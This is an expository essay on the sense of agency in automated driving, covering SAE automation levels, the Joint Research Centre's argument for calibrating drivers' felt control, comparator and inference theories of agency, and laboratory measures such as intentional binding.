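# The Sense of Agency in Automated Driving: Felt Control, Autonomy, Acceptance and Safety

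## What the sense of agency is, and what people control in an automated car

The sense of agency is the feeling of controlling one's own actions and, through them, outside events. Psychologists often study it with simple actions, such as pressing a key to produce a tone. Engineers are also interested in it because machines now perform part of many actions that people used to perform alone, including driving. A driver who turns the wheel normally feels that she is making the car turn. When software does some or all of the steering, that feeling may weaken, or it may persist when it is no longer accurate. Vehicle designers and regulators have begun to ask whether this matters.

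Suppose a woman is driving home on a two-lane road in a car with lane keeping assistance. She glances at a road sign, and the car drifts towards the edge line. A camera behind the windscreen detects the line, and a motor turns the steering wheel a few degrees back. She feels the tug, tightens her grip and carries on. She did all the steering on the trip except for about one second. Who did she feel was steering during that second?

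*The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* (Wen, Kuroki and Asama, 2019) describes an experiment in which a driving simulator corrected the steering only when the vehicle strayed from the road. On a questionnaire, drivers reported significantly less agency with this help than with manual steering, probably because they could easily detect the intervention, according to Wen and colleagues. Even occasional help can apparently reduce felt control, at least in a simulator.

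### Control of the body and control of the car

Moore (2016), in *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?*, defines the sense of agency as the "feeling of control over actions and their consequences". He also describes it as the feeling of being in the driving seat, a metaphor that fits less well when the car steers itself. Wen and colleagues define it as the feeling of controlling one's own actions and, through them, external events. *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* (2026) still gives that as the current definition.

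The longer wording covers both control over one's own body and control over things outside it. Healthy adults can nearly always take control over their own bodies for granted, although schizophrenia and some other disorders impair it. The feeling of control over things outside the body depends more on inference and expectation, so it shifts more easily. Wen and colleagues argue that only control over outside events is relevant in driving automation. The woman in the example takes for granted that she can move her arms, but she may well wonder whether those movements determined where the car went. The two kinds of control overlap a little when a motorised steering wheel moves the driver's hands as well as the car. But she can tell the wheel's pull from her own push, and her doubt is still about the car's path.

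Definitions of the sense of agency differ slightly in which actions they cover. Moore ties the feeling to voluntary actions, whereas *The dynamic bodily self across lifespan* (2026) extends it to involuntary ones, such as a flinch at a loud noise. A driver who jerks the wheel at a bang would have a sense of agency over the swerve under the wider definition, but perhaps not under Moore's.

Moore also separates the feeling of agency from the judgement of agency. The feeling is immediate and unreflective, a "background buzz of control" that accompanies voluntary action. The judgement is the considered belief "I did that", and it draws on context and on what the person already believes. One can occur without the other. Suppose a driver is alone in a car with no assistance systems, and the car twitches on a smooth, straight road. She has no feeling of having done it, but she may conclude that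 she must have moved the wheel, since nothing else in the car could have. If the car had lane keeping assistance, that inference would fail, because the system could have moved the wheel.

### What the feeling is not

The sense of agency is most closely related to body ownership, the feeling that a hand or a foot is one's own. Braun, Debener and colleagues (2018), in *The Senses of Agency and Ownership*, contrast the two and illustrate the sense of agency with the sentence "I am the one who is in control of this car". Either can occur without the other. In the rubber hand illusion, an experimenter strokes a person's hidden hand and a visible rubber hand in time with each other, and most people come to feel that the rubber hand is theirs, although they have moved nothing. Similarly, when a driver rests her hands on the wheel while the car steers itself around a bend, the hands are plainly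 hers, but she is not the one moving them.

Actual control is the influence that a person's actions have on what the vehicle does, whatever she feels. People can feel in control when they are not, as *Rethinking personhood and agency* (2026) notes, and can fail to feel in control when they are playing a central causal role. A driver with a light grip may believe that she steered through a bend when the lane-centring software did. Another driver may override the software all the way through a set of roadworks, determining the car's entire path herself, and still feel that the car was in charge. These mismatches occur because the brain bases the feeling of control on more than who or what actually steered the car.

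Human autonomy is a person's capacity and standing to make her own decisions and act on them. In "autonomous vehicle", the word means only that the vehicle drives without human supervision. A blind man who takes a driverless taxi where and when he chooses exercises his autonomy without touching a control. A delivery driver whose employer dictates every stop and turn may have a vivid sense of agency over the van but almost no say in where it goes. *The dynamic bodily self across lifespan* describes the sense of agency as underpinning the *sense* of autonomy, which is also a feeling and does not show that a person has the standing to decide for herself.

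Responsibility concerns who must answer for the outcome, and the driver's feelings often count for little in deciding that. Under SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a driver who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control switched on is still the driver but is neglecting that role. She might sincerely feel that the car was driving. *Lateral Evasive Maneuver with Shared Control Algorithm* (2024) cites a study in which the human was blamed for an accident if they could have overridden the automation. However, Moore reports arguments that the sense of agency guides how people assign responsibility, and *Criminal Responsibility and Neuroscience* (2019) treats both the criminal act and some experience of authorship as conditions of criminal responsibility. A driver's experience could therefore matter to a criminal court without changing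 her duty on the road.

Trust is roughly an expectation that the machine will do its job, while the sense of agency is an experience of oneself. A passenger who falls asleep in a driverless taxi trusts it a great deal but controls nothing. A driver who grips the wheel hard because she distrusts her lane-keeping system may feel more in control than a driver who likes the system and lets it steer.

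### Levels, roles and layers of decision

How much a person can control depends on how automated the car is. Automation is usually rated from 0 to 5 on a scale from SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineering. *Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles* (Fernández Llorca and Gómez, 2021), a report for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), assigns a human role and a degree of responsibility to each level.

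| SAE level | What the automation does | Human role | Human responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing on a sustained basis; it may warn or briefly intervene | Driver | Full |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Assisted driver | Full |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed while the human supervises | Assisted driver | Full |
| 3 | Drives under set conditions; the human must resume on request | Backup driver | Shared |
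| 4 | Drives under set conditions and reaches a safe state without human help | Passenger | None |
| 5 | As Level 4, under all conditions | Passenger | None |

The levels classify features, not whole cars, so the same car can park itself at one level and cruise on the motorway at another. Levels 1 and above cover only sustained automation. SAE's *J3048* (2024) places lane keeping assistance at Level 0, because it intervenes momentarily and the driver can override it at any time. By this scale, the car in the opening example was not automated when its driver felt the wheel move against her, so anyone who looks for changes in felt control only from Level 1 upwards will miss cases like hers.

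The roles on this scale are those the system is designed for, which may differ from what the person in the seat actually does. Wen and colleagues suggest, for example, that drivers who feel no agency over the vehicle may treat a Level 2 system as if it were Level 3 and stop supervising it.

At Level 3, a backup driver may in theory turn to other things until the car signals for her. Fernández Llorca and Gómez argue that in practice she must pay almost constant attention, because she has to notice relevant failures and respond to them in time. They call the level a perhaps necessary but undesirable step towards higher ones. They also doubt that Level 5 is well defined, since any real system will have some limits on where and when it can drive. The scale may change. The standards catalogue lists ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), the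 international counterpart of the SAE document, as due for revision. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) discusses how the scale has evolved and the criticisms of it.

Driving decisions can also be divided into strategic ones (whether to travel, where to, by which route), tactical ones (whether to overtake, how long to wait at a junction) and operational ones (steering, braking, accelerating). SAE's levels describe the automation of only the tactical and operational decisions. Strategic decisions fall outside what SAE calls the dynamic driving task, and Fernández Llorca and Gómez expect them to stay with the user at every level. A passenger at Level 4 or 5 would still choose the destination, change the route or request a stop. She might also influence some tactical decisions, for instance by asking the car to slow down or not to overtake, although there was no established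 way to do this when Fernández Llorca and Gómez wrote.

They even write that such a vehicle will never decide against the user's commands. But according to the SAE text they quote, some dedicated driverless vehicles may also automate the timing, the route and even the destination, within purposes the user has set.

Given these layers, it is not enough to ask whether a passenger feels in control of the car. A passenger in a driverless taxi may feel fully in control of where she is going but not at all in control of the braking. Standard research on the sense of agency is better suited to studying the braking because, as *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* points out, it has concentrated on overt movements and their effects. The paper proposes adding a "decision-level" agency, and choosing a destination is an obvious candidate for it.

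### Sharing the wheel and trading it

Under shared control, the driver and the automation steer at the same time, and both affect the car's path. Wen and colleagues place this at Levels 1 and 2, where a driver steers and the system modifies the direction. The lane correction in the opening example is a very brief instance of shared control. Under traded control, only one steers at a time. At Level 3, for example, a backup driver hands the whole driving task to the car and later takes it back.

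A takeover request, which SAE terms a "request to intervene", is the vehicle's signal that the human must take over the driving. It can be a sound, a light or a vibration, and it comes when the system fails or nears the limits of the conditions it was designed for. The SAE definitions do not specify what should happen if the human does not respond.

The distinction between shared and traded control matters for felt control because they place different demands on the driver. With shared control, she must work out from moment to moment how much of the car's movement she is controlling. With traded control, the division is clear as long as she knows whose turn it is, and the main difficulty is the handover, when she must suddenly take full control after having none.

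### The Joint Research Centre's argument

In their 2021 report Fernández Llorca and Gómez argued that designers should attend to the feeling itself. They were applying to vehicles a list of seven requirements for "trustworthy" artificial intelligence, written by an expert group, and the first requirement on the list is human agency and oversight. ("Trustworthy" in this usage is the name of the whole framework. It does not mean that people trust the car.)

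The report is advice, not law. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, published it with a notice that the findings imply no policy position of the Commission. *Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), a short JRC policy brief, repeats the argument and suggests that future European approval rules for vehicles could include such requirements.

Set out as premises, with the conclusion last, the argument runs as follows.

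1. Agency is a feeling of control over actions and their consequences, and it can diverge from the control that a person actually has.
2. This feeling bears on human autonomy and fundamental rights, and on whether people believe that a technology serves their goals.
3. The feeling weakens as automation rises, so a passenger at Level 4 or 5 will have much less of it than an assisted or backup driver.
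4. Without an appropriate sense of agency, people either leave the technology unused (disuse), which harms acceptance, or rely on it more than it warrants (misuse), which harms safety.
5. Vehicles should therefore calibrate the feeling, adjusting it until neither disuse nor misuse occurs.

The report moves from the feeling of control to rights in half a sentence, although this step is important to its argument. The requirement for human agency and oversight comes from the principle of respect for human autonomy, and under it vehicles must support people's informed decisions. A person can feel in control without being able to make any such decision, so the link between the feeling and the right needs a separate argument.

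The premise about disuse and misuse is odd in a different way, since the same shortfall is supposed to produce two opposite kinds of behaviour. Fernández Llorca and Gómez partly resolve this by using different people as examples. Their example of disuse is the person who wants to keep control of the driving and so has less intention of using an automated car. Their example of misuse is the assisted or backup driver who disengages and then struggles to resume manual control. A passenger at Level 4 has no driving to resume, so the safety half of the argument applies only at Levels 1 to 3. At Levels 4 and 5, where felt control should be lowest, the case has to rest on acceptance and autonomy.

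The report concludes that calibration should happen through the interface between human and vehicle, and that how the two interact matters more than which of them does what. But the definition targets a pattern of behaviour and does not require the calibrated feeling to be true. Fernández Llorca and Gómez extend the idea to pedestrians, and cite with approval the placebo buttons at some crossings, which do not affect the lights but, on their account, discourage people from crossing when they should not. A stop button in a driverless taxi that had no effect, but kept passengers content to ride, would meet the same definition.

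## Why felt control can differ from actual control

A stop button that does nothing could keep passengers content only if people can feel control they do not have. Psychologists have produced this false feeling in the laboratory, as well as the opposite error, in which people do something but believe someone else did it. Both errors are easier to understand after considering a case where the feeling is accurate, such as turning the steering wheel in a car with no assistance systems.

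### Predicting the result of a turn

For decades the leading explanation of felt control has been the comparator model. On this theory, felt control arises when the predicted result of an action matches the perceived result. *Measuring embodiment*, a review of methods for studying prosthetic devices, gives the sequence in general terms. On a left-hand bend it would run roughly like this:

1. The driver intends to follow the bend, and her brain sends a motor command to the muscles of her arms.
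2. A copy of the command, the "efference copy", goes to a predictive model elsewhere in the brain, which has learned what such commands usually lead to.
3. The predictive model generates the feedback to expect: the resistance of the rim, the movement of her hands, the road swinging across the windscreen, the sideways push of the seat.
4. The actual feedback arrives through her skin, muscles, eyes and inner ear.
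5. The brain compares the two. If they match, she experiences the turn as her own. If they do not, the experience weakens, and the movement seems to come from outside.

One attraction of the model is that it explains how the brain could quickly tell self-caused sensations from others. Synofzik, Vosgerau and Voss (2013), in *The experience of agency*, point out that the brain has to do this continuously, and that even a tiny delay would make the visible world seem unstable. In the model, the brain avoids the delay by predicting the feedback before it arrives.

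If a lane keeping assistance motor turns the wheel when the driver has sent no command, the feedback matches no prediction and she notices the tug. If the motor adds a little force while she is already steering the same way, the mismatch may be too small to notice. She should then feel that she made the whole turn. So even under the comparator model, a driver can be partly wrong about who did what.

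### What the comparison leaves out

The model explains a driver's sense of control over her arms better than her sense of control over her car. Wen and colleagues note that a driver who shares control with automation usually cannot predict the vehicle's motion exactly. Taken strictly, the model implies that she should feel little control while the automation is operating. Yet people can feel strongly in control when they achieve their goal, even if the movements along the way did not match their predictions. Wen and colleagues therefore suggest a higher-level comparison between what the vehicle does and what the driver meant it to do.

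That would preserve part of the model, but it would also make it much easier for a driver to feel in control when she isn't. If a lane-centring system keeps the car where she wants it, the higher-level comparison will produce a match whether or not she is steering.

Some evidence from brain surgery is harder to explain this way. Moore and Fletcher (2012), in *Sense of agency in health and disease*, describe a study in which Desmurget and colleagues electrically stimulated the brains of seven patients during operations. Stimulating the inferior parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, made patients feel that they intended to move. With a stronger current, they reported that they had moved, although the researchers detected no movement. The patients felt that they had acted even though there was no feedback from a movement for the brain to compare with a prediction.

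When the team stimulated the dorsal premotor cortex, which is further forward, the patients instead moved without feeling it. This is less clearly an error about control, because the electrode caused the movement. A patient who felt that she had done nothing was right, even if she was wrong about whether her arm had moved.

Synofzik and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a pleasant or unpleasant outcome changed how people perceived the action that had led to it. Supporters of the comparator model could adjust it to fit each of these results, but according to Synofzik and colleagues, many different adjustments are possible and the model gives no guidance on which to make.

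### Inferring "I did it"

In *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999), Wegner and Wheatley proposed instead that people infer that they caused an action in much the same way as they infer that one billiard ball set another moving. If you were looking at a tree on a windless day, and a certain branch twice moved just after you thought it was about to, they expect you would begin to feel that you were moving it. They think people come to feel that they move their own limbs in the same way.

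The inference requires that the thought come shortly before the action (priority), that it fit the action (consistency), and that no other cause be apparent (exclusivity). Wegner and Wheatley guessed that the longest gap between thought and action is either about 3 seconds, based on how long a perception stays stable before the mind wanders, or about 30 seconds, based on the limits of short-term memory.

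If a driver thinks "left here" and then sees the car turn left, her thought meets the conditions of priority and consistency because it came before the turn and matched it, whoever steered. Exclusivity is harder to meet in an automated car, because the system is always another possible cause. But if she has forgotten that the system is on, she may feel that she alone caused the turn.

The conditions can also go unmet when a person is actually in control. Wegner and Wheatley give the example of someone who gets into the car on a day off and absently drives to work. She does all the steering, but she would have little feeling of having willed the trip because she never consciously considered it beforehand.

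The conditions do not require that the thought really caused the action. Wegner later wrote that the experience of will shows that we think we caused an action, and is "not a revelation of the causal sequence" behind it.

### The "I Spy" experiment

To test the priority condition, Wegner and Wheatley built a device like a Ouija board. Each of 51 students sat opposite a confederate, an assistant who posed as another student. Both put their fingertips on a small board mounted on a computer mouse and moved a cursor in slow circles over a picture of about 50 small objects from the book *I Spy*. About every 30 seconds, the student heard music through headphones as a signal to stop the cursor. After each stop, the student rated it from 0 ("I allowed the stop to happen") to 100 ("I intended to make the stop").

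On most trials the confederate let the student stop the cursor wherever she liked, but on four trials he or she secretly forced it to stop on a chosen object, such as a swan. The student also heard the word "swan" in her headphones 30 seconds, 5 seconds or 1 second before the stop, or 1 second after it.

On average, the students rated the forced stops as 52% intended, only slightly less than the 56% they gave to the stops they were free to make. They rated forced stops as more intended when the word came 1 or 5 seconds before the stop than when it came 30 seconds before or 1 second after, as the priority condition predicts.

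Wegner and Wheatley also checked whether hearing the words had drawn the students towards the objects, in which case the students would have helped cause the forced stops. This does not seem to have happened. On free trials, the cursor stopped on average 7.6 centimetres from an object the student had just heard named, and 7.8 centimetres from it when the word named something that was not in the picture.

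This evidence is suggestive but not strong. The confederate could not always force a stop cleanly, so only 27 to 40 students gave a usable rating at each time interval, and only eight did so at all four intervals. The scale is also awkward because no point on it means "my partner did it".

The students also had their fingers on a moving board throughout. They may have correctly felt that they were taking part in a joint movement, and then overestimated their share of it. This is a smaller mistake than feeling that they had done something they had no part in. It is also more relevant to shared control of a car, because a driver with her hands on the wheel is taking part too.

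### Feeling control over someone else's hands

In *Vicarious Agency* (2004), Wegner, Sparrow and Winerman removed the shared movement. Each participant faced a mirror with her arms at her sides under a smock. A helper stood out of sight behind her and reached forward through the sleeves, so that the helper's gloved hands appeared where her own would be. The helper followed 26 recorded instructions, such as to wave or give the OK sign. Of the 33 participants, 16 also heard the instructions and 17 heard nothing.

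Afterwards, the participants rated how much control they had felt over the arms and how much they had felt they were willing the arms to move, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much). The average of the two ratings was 3.00 for participants who had heard the instructions and 2.05 for those who had not.

In a second experiment, with 137 students, instructions heard through headphones raised felt control only when they matched the movements. Felt control was 2.46 with matching instructions, 1.77 with mismatched instructions and 1.74 with silence. When the helper snapped a rubber band against her own wrist at the end, students who had heard matching instructions showed a stronger skin response than the others. They were therefore probably not just giving the answers they thought the experimenters wanted. However, the strength of the skin response was not significantly related to the ratings of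 control, so it may reflect empathy with the arms rather than a sense of having moved them.

In a third experiment, with 123 students, Wegner and colleagues varied the timing of the instructions. Students who heard them 3 seconds early rated their felt control at 2.55 on average. Those who heard them 3 seconds late averaged 1.71, no higher than those who heard none (1.82). Students who made small matching movements under the smock felt the most control, averaging 2.87. Others tapped their legs at each instruction, which did not match the movements they saw. They still averaged 2.32, though the difference from students who had no advance instruction narrowly missed statistical significance.

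All these averages lie below 4, the midpoint of the scale. The participants did not come to believe that they were operating someone else's arms. Hearing what was coming made them feel somewhat more control, although they had none. Even this increase is a problem for the comparator model, because no command from the participant's brain was moving the hands in the mirror.

If the effect carries over to vehicles, a car that announces each manoeuvre a few seconds ahead could increase a passenger's felt control without giving her any more influence over the route or steering. This is still conjecture, because none of these experiments involved a vehicle.

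### Real control that goes unfelt

People can also control an action without feeling that they do, most easily when someone else could plausibly have performed it. Wegner and Wheatley discuss facilitated communication, a technique in which a helper steadies the hand of a person with a communication disorder at a keyboard. The helpers produce all the content of the messages, yet they have a strong sense that the other person is communicating.

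Wegner and Fuller reproduced this in the laboratory. A student put her fingers on "yes" and "no" keys, and a confederate rested her fingers on top. The experimenter asked the student to sense the confederate's unconscious muscle movements and answer on her behalf. The student then heard easy questions, such as whether Washington, DC is the capital of the United States. She believed that the confederate could hear them too, but the confederate heard nothing and made no relevant movements.

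The students answered 87% of the questions correctly. They attributed 37% of the influence over the answers to the confederate, although the confederate was inactive and the students had full control.

A driver might make the same mistake if her lane-centring system had switched off without her noticing. She would be doing all the steering but might still attribute part of it to the car.

### Feeling first, judgement afterwards

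Wegner's account also has problems. Synofzik and colleagues object that an inference made after the action would come too late to distinguish self-produced sensations from external ones from moment to moment, and that any distraction or mistaken belief could disrupt it. The inference also seems to require concepts such as "I" and "cause", yet crickets can make the same distinction and probably lack these concepts.

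Synofzik and colleagues propose that the sense of agency arises in two steps. The feeling of agency comes first and needs no concepts, and a judgement of agency follows if the situation calls for one. The judgement draws on the feeling, but context, beliefs and social norms can also influence it. The comparator model mainly explains the feeling, while Wegner's conditions mainly describe the judgement. The two theories are therefore less opposed than they look, and each goes wrong when its supporters apply it to both steps.

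Beliefs about who caused an outcome can also affect how much control a person feels. Moore and Fletcher describe an experiment in which some participants were told that they had caused an outcome and others that a confederate had. Those who believed the confederate had caused it showed weaker intentional binding. Intentional binding is the perceived shortening of the interval between a voluntary action and its effect, and many researchers use it as an indirect sign of felt control.

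Students in the "I Spy" and mirror studies gave considered ratings, so their errors are most clearly errors of judgement. The patients who felt that they had moved are better evidence that the immediate feeling of control can also be mistaken.

### Weighing the cues

If both kinds of theory are partly right, the brain needs some way to combine the evidence. Synofzik and colleagues, like Moore and Fletcher, favour cue integration, the idea from perception research that people generally weight each cue by its reliability. For example, people who judge an object's size by sight and touch rely mostly on sight, but they shift towards touch when an experimenter makes the visual information noisier.

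Moore and Fletcher give the standard formula for perception and argue that felt control follows the same principle. Applied to felt control, it reads:

$$\hat{A} = \sum_i w_i \hat{A}_i \qquad \text{with} \qquad w_i = \frac{1/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j 1/\sigma_j^2}$$

Here $\hat{A}_i$ is the amount of control that cue $i$ indicates, and $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of that cue, meaning how much its value would scatter if the same situation were repeated. A cue's reliability is the inverse of its variance. The weights add up to 1, and $\hat{A}$ is the resulting felt control.

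In an example with invented numbers, a driver is on a motorway with lane centring switched on, and control is scored from 0 (none) to 1 (full). One cue is how closely the car's movement follows her hands. It gives a value of 0.3, but with a high variance of 0.09, because small corrections on a straight road are hard to feel. The other cue is performance, meaning how well the car is doing what she wants. It gives 0.9, with a low variance of 0.01.

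The reliabilities are 1/0.09, or about 11, and 1/0.01, or 100. The movement cue therefore gets a weight of 0.1 and the performance cue a weight of 0.9:

$$0.1 \times 0.3 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.84$$

Now swap the variances, so that she can feel the steering clearly but has trouble telling how well the car is doing, perhaps in fog:

$$0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.36$$

Both cues have the same values as before, and her actual control need not have changed. Her felt control has fallen by more than half because one cue became clearer and the other noisier.

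The variance of the combined estimate is 1 divided by the sum of the reliabilities, or 0.009 here, which is slightly lower than the variance of the best single cue. Combining cues reduces random error, but it does not correct a cue with an error that goes in the same direction every time, so a precise estimate can still be wrong. For example, when lane centring keeps the car in its lane, good performance is poor evidence that the driver is in control, however steady that performance is.

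Moore and Fletcher prefer a Bayesian version, which also includes what the person believed beforehand. If that belief has a bell-shaped distribution, it enters the formula as one more cue. Suppose the motorway driver firmly believes that lane centring leaves her with little control, say 0.2 with a variance of 0.01. Adding this belief to the original two cues lowers her felt control from 0.84 to about 0.54. A driver who did not know about the system would stay at 0.84 in the same car on the same road.

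Some cues that affect felt control arise before the action. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian, 2022) describes research suggesting that people feel more control over an action when it was easy to prepare or choose. That ease has little to do with how much influence the action had.

Moore and Fletcher find the evidence for applying the formula to felt control convincing but indirect. Much of it comes from experiments on intentional binding, in which outside cues had more influence when signals from the person's own movement were weak or absent. Synofzik and colleagues warn that binding may reflect any perceived causal link, not agency in particular. A more direct test would vary the reliability of two agency cues separately, as researchers have done for sight and touch. The formula also assumes that all the cues estimate the same quantity, which is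 less clearly true of hand movements and lane position than of the seen and felt size of a block.

### Errors in both directions in one task

Nakashima and Kumada (2020), in *Explicit Sense of Agency in an Automatic Control Situation*, found both kinds of error in one task that resembles braking. Their 27 participants watched a circle move across a screen and pressed a key to stop it. In each block of 60 trials, the key worked on 15. On the other 45, the circle stopped by itself, whatever the participant did. The experimenters had told participants that this would sometimes happen. After each trial, participants rated from 1 to 100 how much they felt they had stopped the circle themselves.

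Only some blocks had a target square to stop in. The circle either stopped instantly or slowed down gradually, as a car does. The target and the gradual stop each raised felt control when participants had no actual control, and lowered it when they did.

Nakashima and Kumada attribute the effect of the gradual stop to timing. When the circle stops abruptly, it is fairly obvious whether the key press stopped it, but when it slows gradually, people cannot tell exactly when the braking began. In terms of cue integration, the timing cue becomes less reliable, so people who have control and people who don't give more similar ratings of how much control they felt.

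Overall, the participants still gave higher ratings when they were actually in control. But when there was both a target and a gradual stop, the combination most like pulling up at a stop line, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.067).

### In what sense the feeling is subjective

Fernández Llorca and Gómez describe agency as "not strictly a physical phenomenon but a subjective feeling" influenced by context, background beliefs and social norms. Their source is Silva's *Increasing Perceived Agency in Human-AI Interactions* (2019), a case study of a voice interface that Uber was developing for its drivers. Silva studied how drivers talked to the interface and did not test whether felt control matches actual control. The claim about agency comes from the study's literature review, which cites Synofzik and colleagues.

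The point changed slightly from one paper to the next. Synofzik and colleagues hold that social norms enter at the stage of judgement, and Silva also uses the term "judgement of agency" in this passage, but Fernández Llorca and Gómez apply the point to the sense of agency as a whole. Silva mentions only people who feel *more* in control than they are, and Fernández Llorca and Gómez add "or less". The students who gave away credit for their own answers show that this addition is right.

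"Physical" has a narrow meaning in Silva's text. It refers to the bodily side of agency, such as the force a driver feels in a curve. To say that agency is not strictly physical is to say that such bodily signals do not settle how much control a person feels. Spelled out, the claim has three parts:

- The feeling is first-personal. It is the experience of a particular person, and another person in the same seat with the same actual control might not share it.
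- It can err in both directions, as the experiments above show.
- Beliefs, context and social norms shape it.

The evidence is stronger for belief and context than for social norms. The experiment in which people heard who had caused the outcome supports the role of belief, and the gradual stops in Nakashima and Kumada's study support the role of context. For social norms, Pagliari and colleagues cite a finding that people feel less agency when they act under coercive orders than when they choose freely. This shows that the social situation matters but does not isolate the effect of a norm.

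One objection is that the feeling of control is physical, since it has causes in the muscles and the brain, and surgeons can produce it with an electrode. *A Predictive Processing Model of Perception and Action for Self-Other Distinction* cites an imaging study that found two brain networks, a "leading" one that checks whether the predicted outcome occurs and a "lagging" one that helps to form the conscious experience. Other researchers look for signs of the feeling in the brain's electrical activity.

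This objection refutes any claim that felt control has no physical basis, but not Silva's narrower claim. Even a perfect brain recording would show only whether the driver felt in control. An investigator would still need data from the car to find out whether the driver or the automation had steered.

A more serious objection, with considerable merit, is that the feeling of control is usually accurate and that the illusions come from contrived laboratory set-ups. Synofzik and colleagues regard signals from one's own movements as normally fast and reliable, and Wegner and Wheatley accept that the real and apparent causes of action probably correspond some of the time. But none of these studies estimates how often people are right in daily life.

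The everyday accuracy of felt control may not carry over to automated cars. The feeling is accurate when the cues behind it occur together with actual control. In an ordinary car they nearly always do. If the driver has her hands on the wheel and the car goes where she wants, she is almost certainly the one steering. With lane centring, the car goes where she wants whether or not she is steering. Pagliari and colleagues call illusions of control commonplace when people interact with automated systems.

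The feeling of control is both subjective and physical, so calling it "subjective rather than physical" is too strong. A more defensible claim is that felt control depends on a person's evidence about her control, which can mislead her even when it is usually reliable.

If context and belief shape felt control as much as Fernández Llorca and Gómez say, the degree of automation cannot determine it alone. This is a problem for their expectation that a passenger at Level 4 or 5 will feel much less control than an assisted or backup driver "just because of the degree of automation". A passenger who hears each manoeuvre announced might feel more control than they expect, and an assisted driver who thinks the car did the steering she did herself might feel less.

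## How the sense of agency is measured

The simplest way to find out whether announcing each manoeuvre makes a passenger feel more in control is to ask her. Psychologists have also developed indirect measures of this feeling, based on how strong a sensation seems, when it seems to occur, the brain's electrical activity and people's behaviour. Most of these come from laboratory tasks in which someone presses a key to produce an effect, and they are hard to use in a moving car.

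### Ratings

Experimenters may ask people whether they controlled something (yes or no), have them sort trials into "I did it" and "something else did it", or ask for a rating, say from 1 to 7. They then compare the average answers between conditions. The format affects the results a little. Wen and colleagues note that scales with many points tend to show a more gradual change than yes-or-no questions.

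Researchers usually ask drivers about their sense of agency after the drive. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026), 24 people steered through simulated overtaking runs of about 103 seconds each. After each automated run, they rated from 1 to 10 their agreement with statements such as "I felt that I had sufficient control over the automated vehicle". In every automated run, the car at some point steered towards a motorcycle. A driver who felt in control except during those few seconds had to combine both experiences in one rating. Asking her during the run would have interrupted the driving and might have made her pay more attention to the wheel.

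People can also reinterpret an experience before they report it. Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian (2023), in *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control*, left out ratings of control for this reason, and because people may give socially desirable answers. They also worried that participants who had just reported feeling in control would then rate the system as more acceptable. Any study that links felt control to acceptance through two questionnaires has this problem, since the first answers may influence the second.

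According to Wen and colleagues, participants who notice that an experiment has several conditions tend to give each one a different rating, even if they feel equally in control in all of them. In many experiments that delayed the result of an action, ratings fell steadily as the delay grew, although participants still perceived that they had caused the result. A driver who tries a car with no assistance, then some, then a lot, might answer 9, 6 and 3 mainly because she noticed three settings. Giving each driver only one setting could avoid this problem but would require many more drivers.

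The wording of a rating question also matters. Gutzeit, Forster and colleagues, in *Explicit Sense of Agency Ratings Capture Distinct Constructs*, conclude that ratings of control, responsibility and predictability are not interchangeable, although researchers have often treated them that way. For example, a passenger may find a driverless taxi perfectly predictable but feel no control over it. Even a well-worded rating mixes the immediate feeling of agency with the considered judgement of it, as Applebaum, Netzer and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Body Knows Better*.

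### Sensory attenuation

People usually perceive a touch or a sound as weaker when they produce it themselves. This effect, called sensory attenuation, is why people cannot tickle themselves. Experimenters measure it by having participants rate the intensity of the same stimulus when they cause it and when someone else does, and they take the difference as a sign of felt control. Wen and colleagues give two explanations. The brain may cancel the feedback it has predicted, or the stimulus may increase neurons' activity less because they are already active in expectation of it.

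Sensory attenuation is a useful measure only over short delays. It weakens as the delay between action and result grows, but only up to about 200 milliseconds (ms), so it could not distinguish a car that responds after 300 ms from one that responds after 600 ms. It also often fails to correlate with ratings when expectations and inferences influence how much control people feel, as they do in an automated car.

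A driver would also need a separate stimulus to rate, but on a bend she experiences the resistance of the wheel, the sideways pull and the moving view together and continuously.

### Intentional binding

Intentional binding is a measure of perceived time. In the original procedure, a participant watches a clock hand that goes round once every 2,560 ms and reports where it was when something happened. Wen and colleagues describe four blocks of trials:

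1. **Action baseline.** She presses a key whenever she likes and nothing follows. She reports when she pressed it.
2. **Tone baseline.** A tone sounds at a random time. She reports when she heard it.
3. **Action operant.** She presses the key and a tone follows 250 ms later. She reports when she pressed the key.
4. **Tone operant.** She presses the key and the tone follows as before, but she reports when she heard the tone.

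Suppose that, on average, she judges her key press to be 15 ms later when a tone follows than at baseline, and the tone to be 45 ms earlier when she causes it than at baseline. The action and the tone have moved towards each other in her perception:

$$250 - 15 - 45 = 190 \text{ ms}$$

The interval has shrunk by 60 ms, of which 15 ms is action binding and 45 ms is outcome binding. Subtracting the baselines removes constant errors, such as always reading the clock 20 ms late, because they occur in all four blocks. But the shifts are so small that researchers have to average over many trials. In 15 ms, the clock hand moves only about two degrees.

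Interval estimation is simpler, because participants only estimate the time between the action and the result. It cannot show whether the perceived time of the action or of the result shifted, and it still requires many trials. In Vantrepotte and colleagues' study, each participant completed 432 trials over two days, and the team excluded six of the 40 participants because their estimates were too weakly related to the actual delays.

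As is common, Vantrepotte and colleagues calculated binding by subtracting the actual delay from the perceived delay. Kong, Vernet and Farnè (2026) object in *The sense of agency in near and far space* that this difference is only an error in judging time. To measure binding, researchers must compare voluntary actions with a baseline, such as trials in which an experimenter pushes the participant's finger down.

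In an invented example, assistance raises a driver's estimate of the delay after her own key press from 300 to 340 ms, and her estimate after a passive press from 350 to 390 ms. Binding, the difference between the two estimates, is 50 ms with and without assistance, so assistance has only changed how she perceives time in general. Without the passive presses, her longer estimates would have looked like weaker binding.

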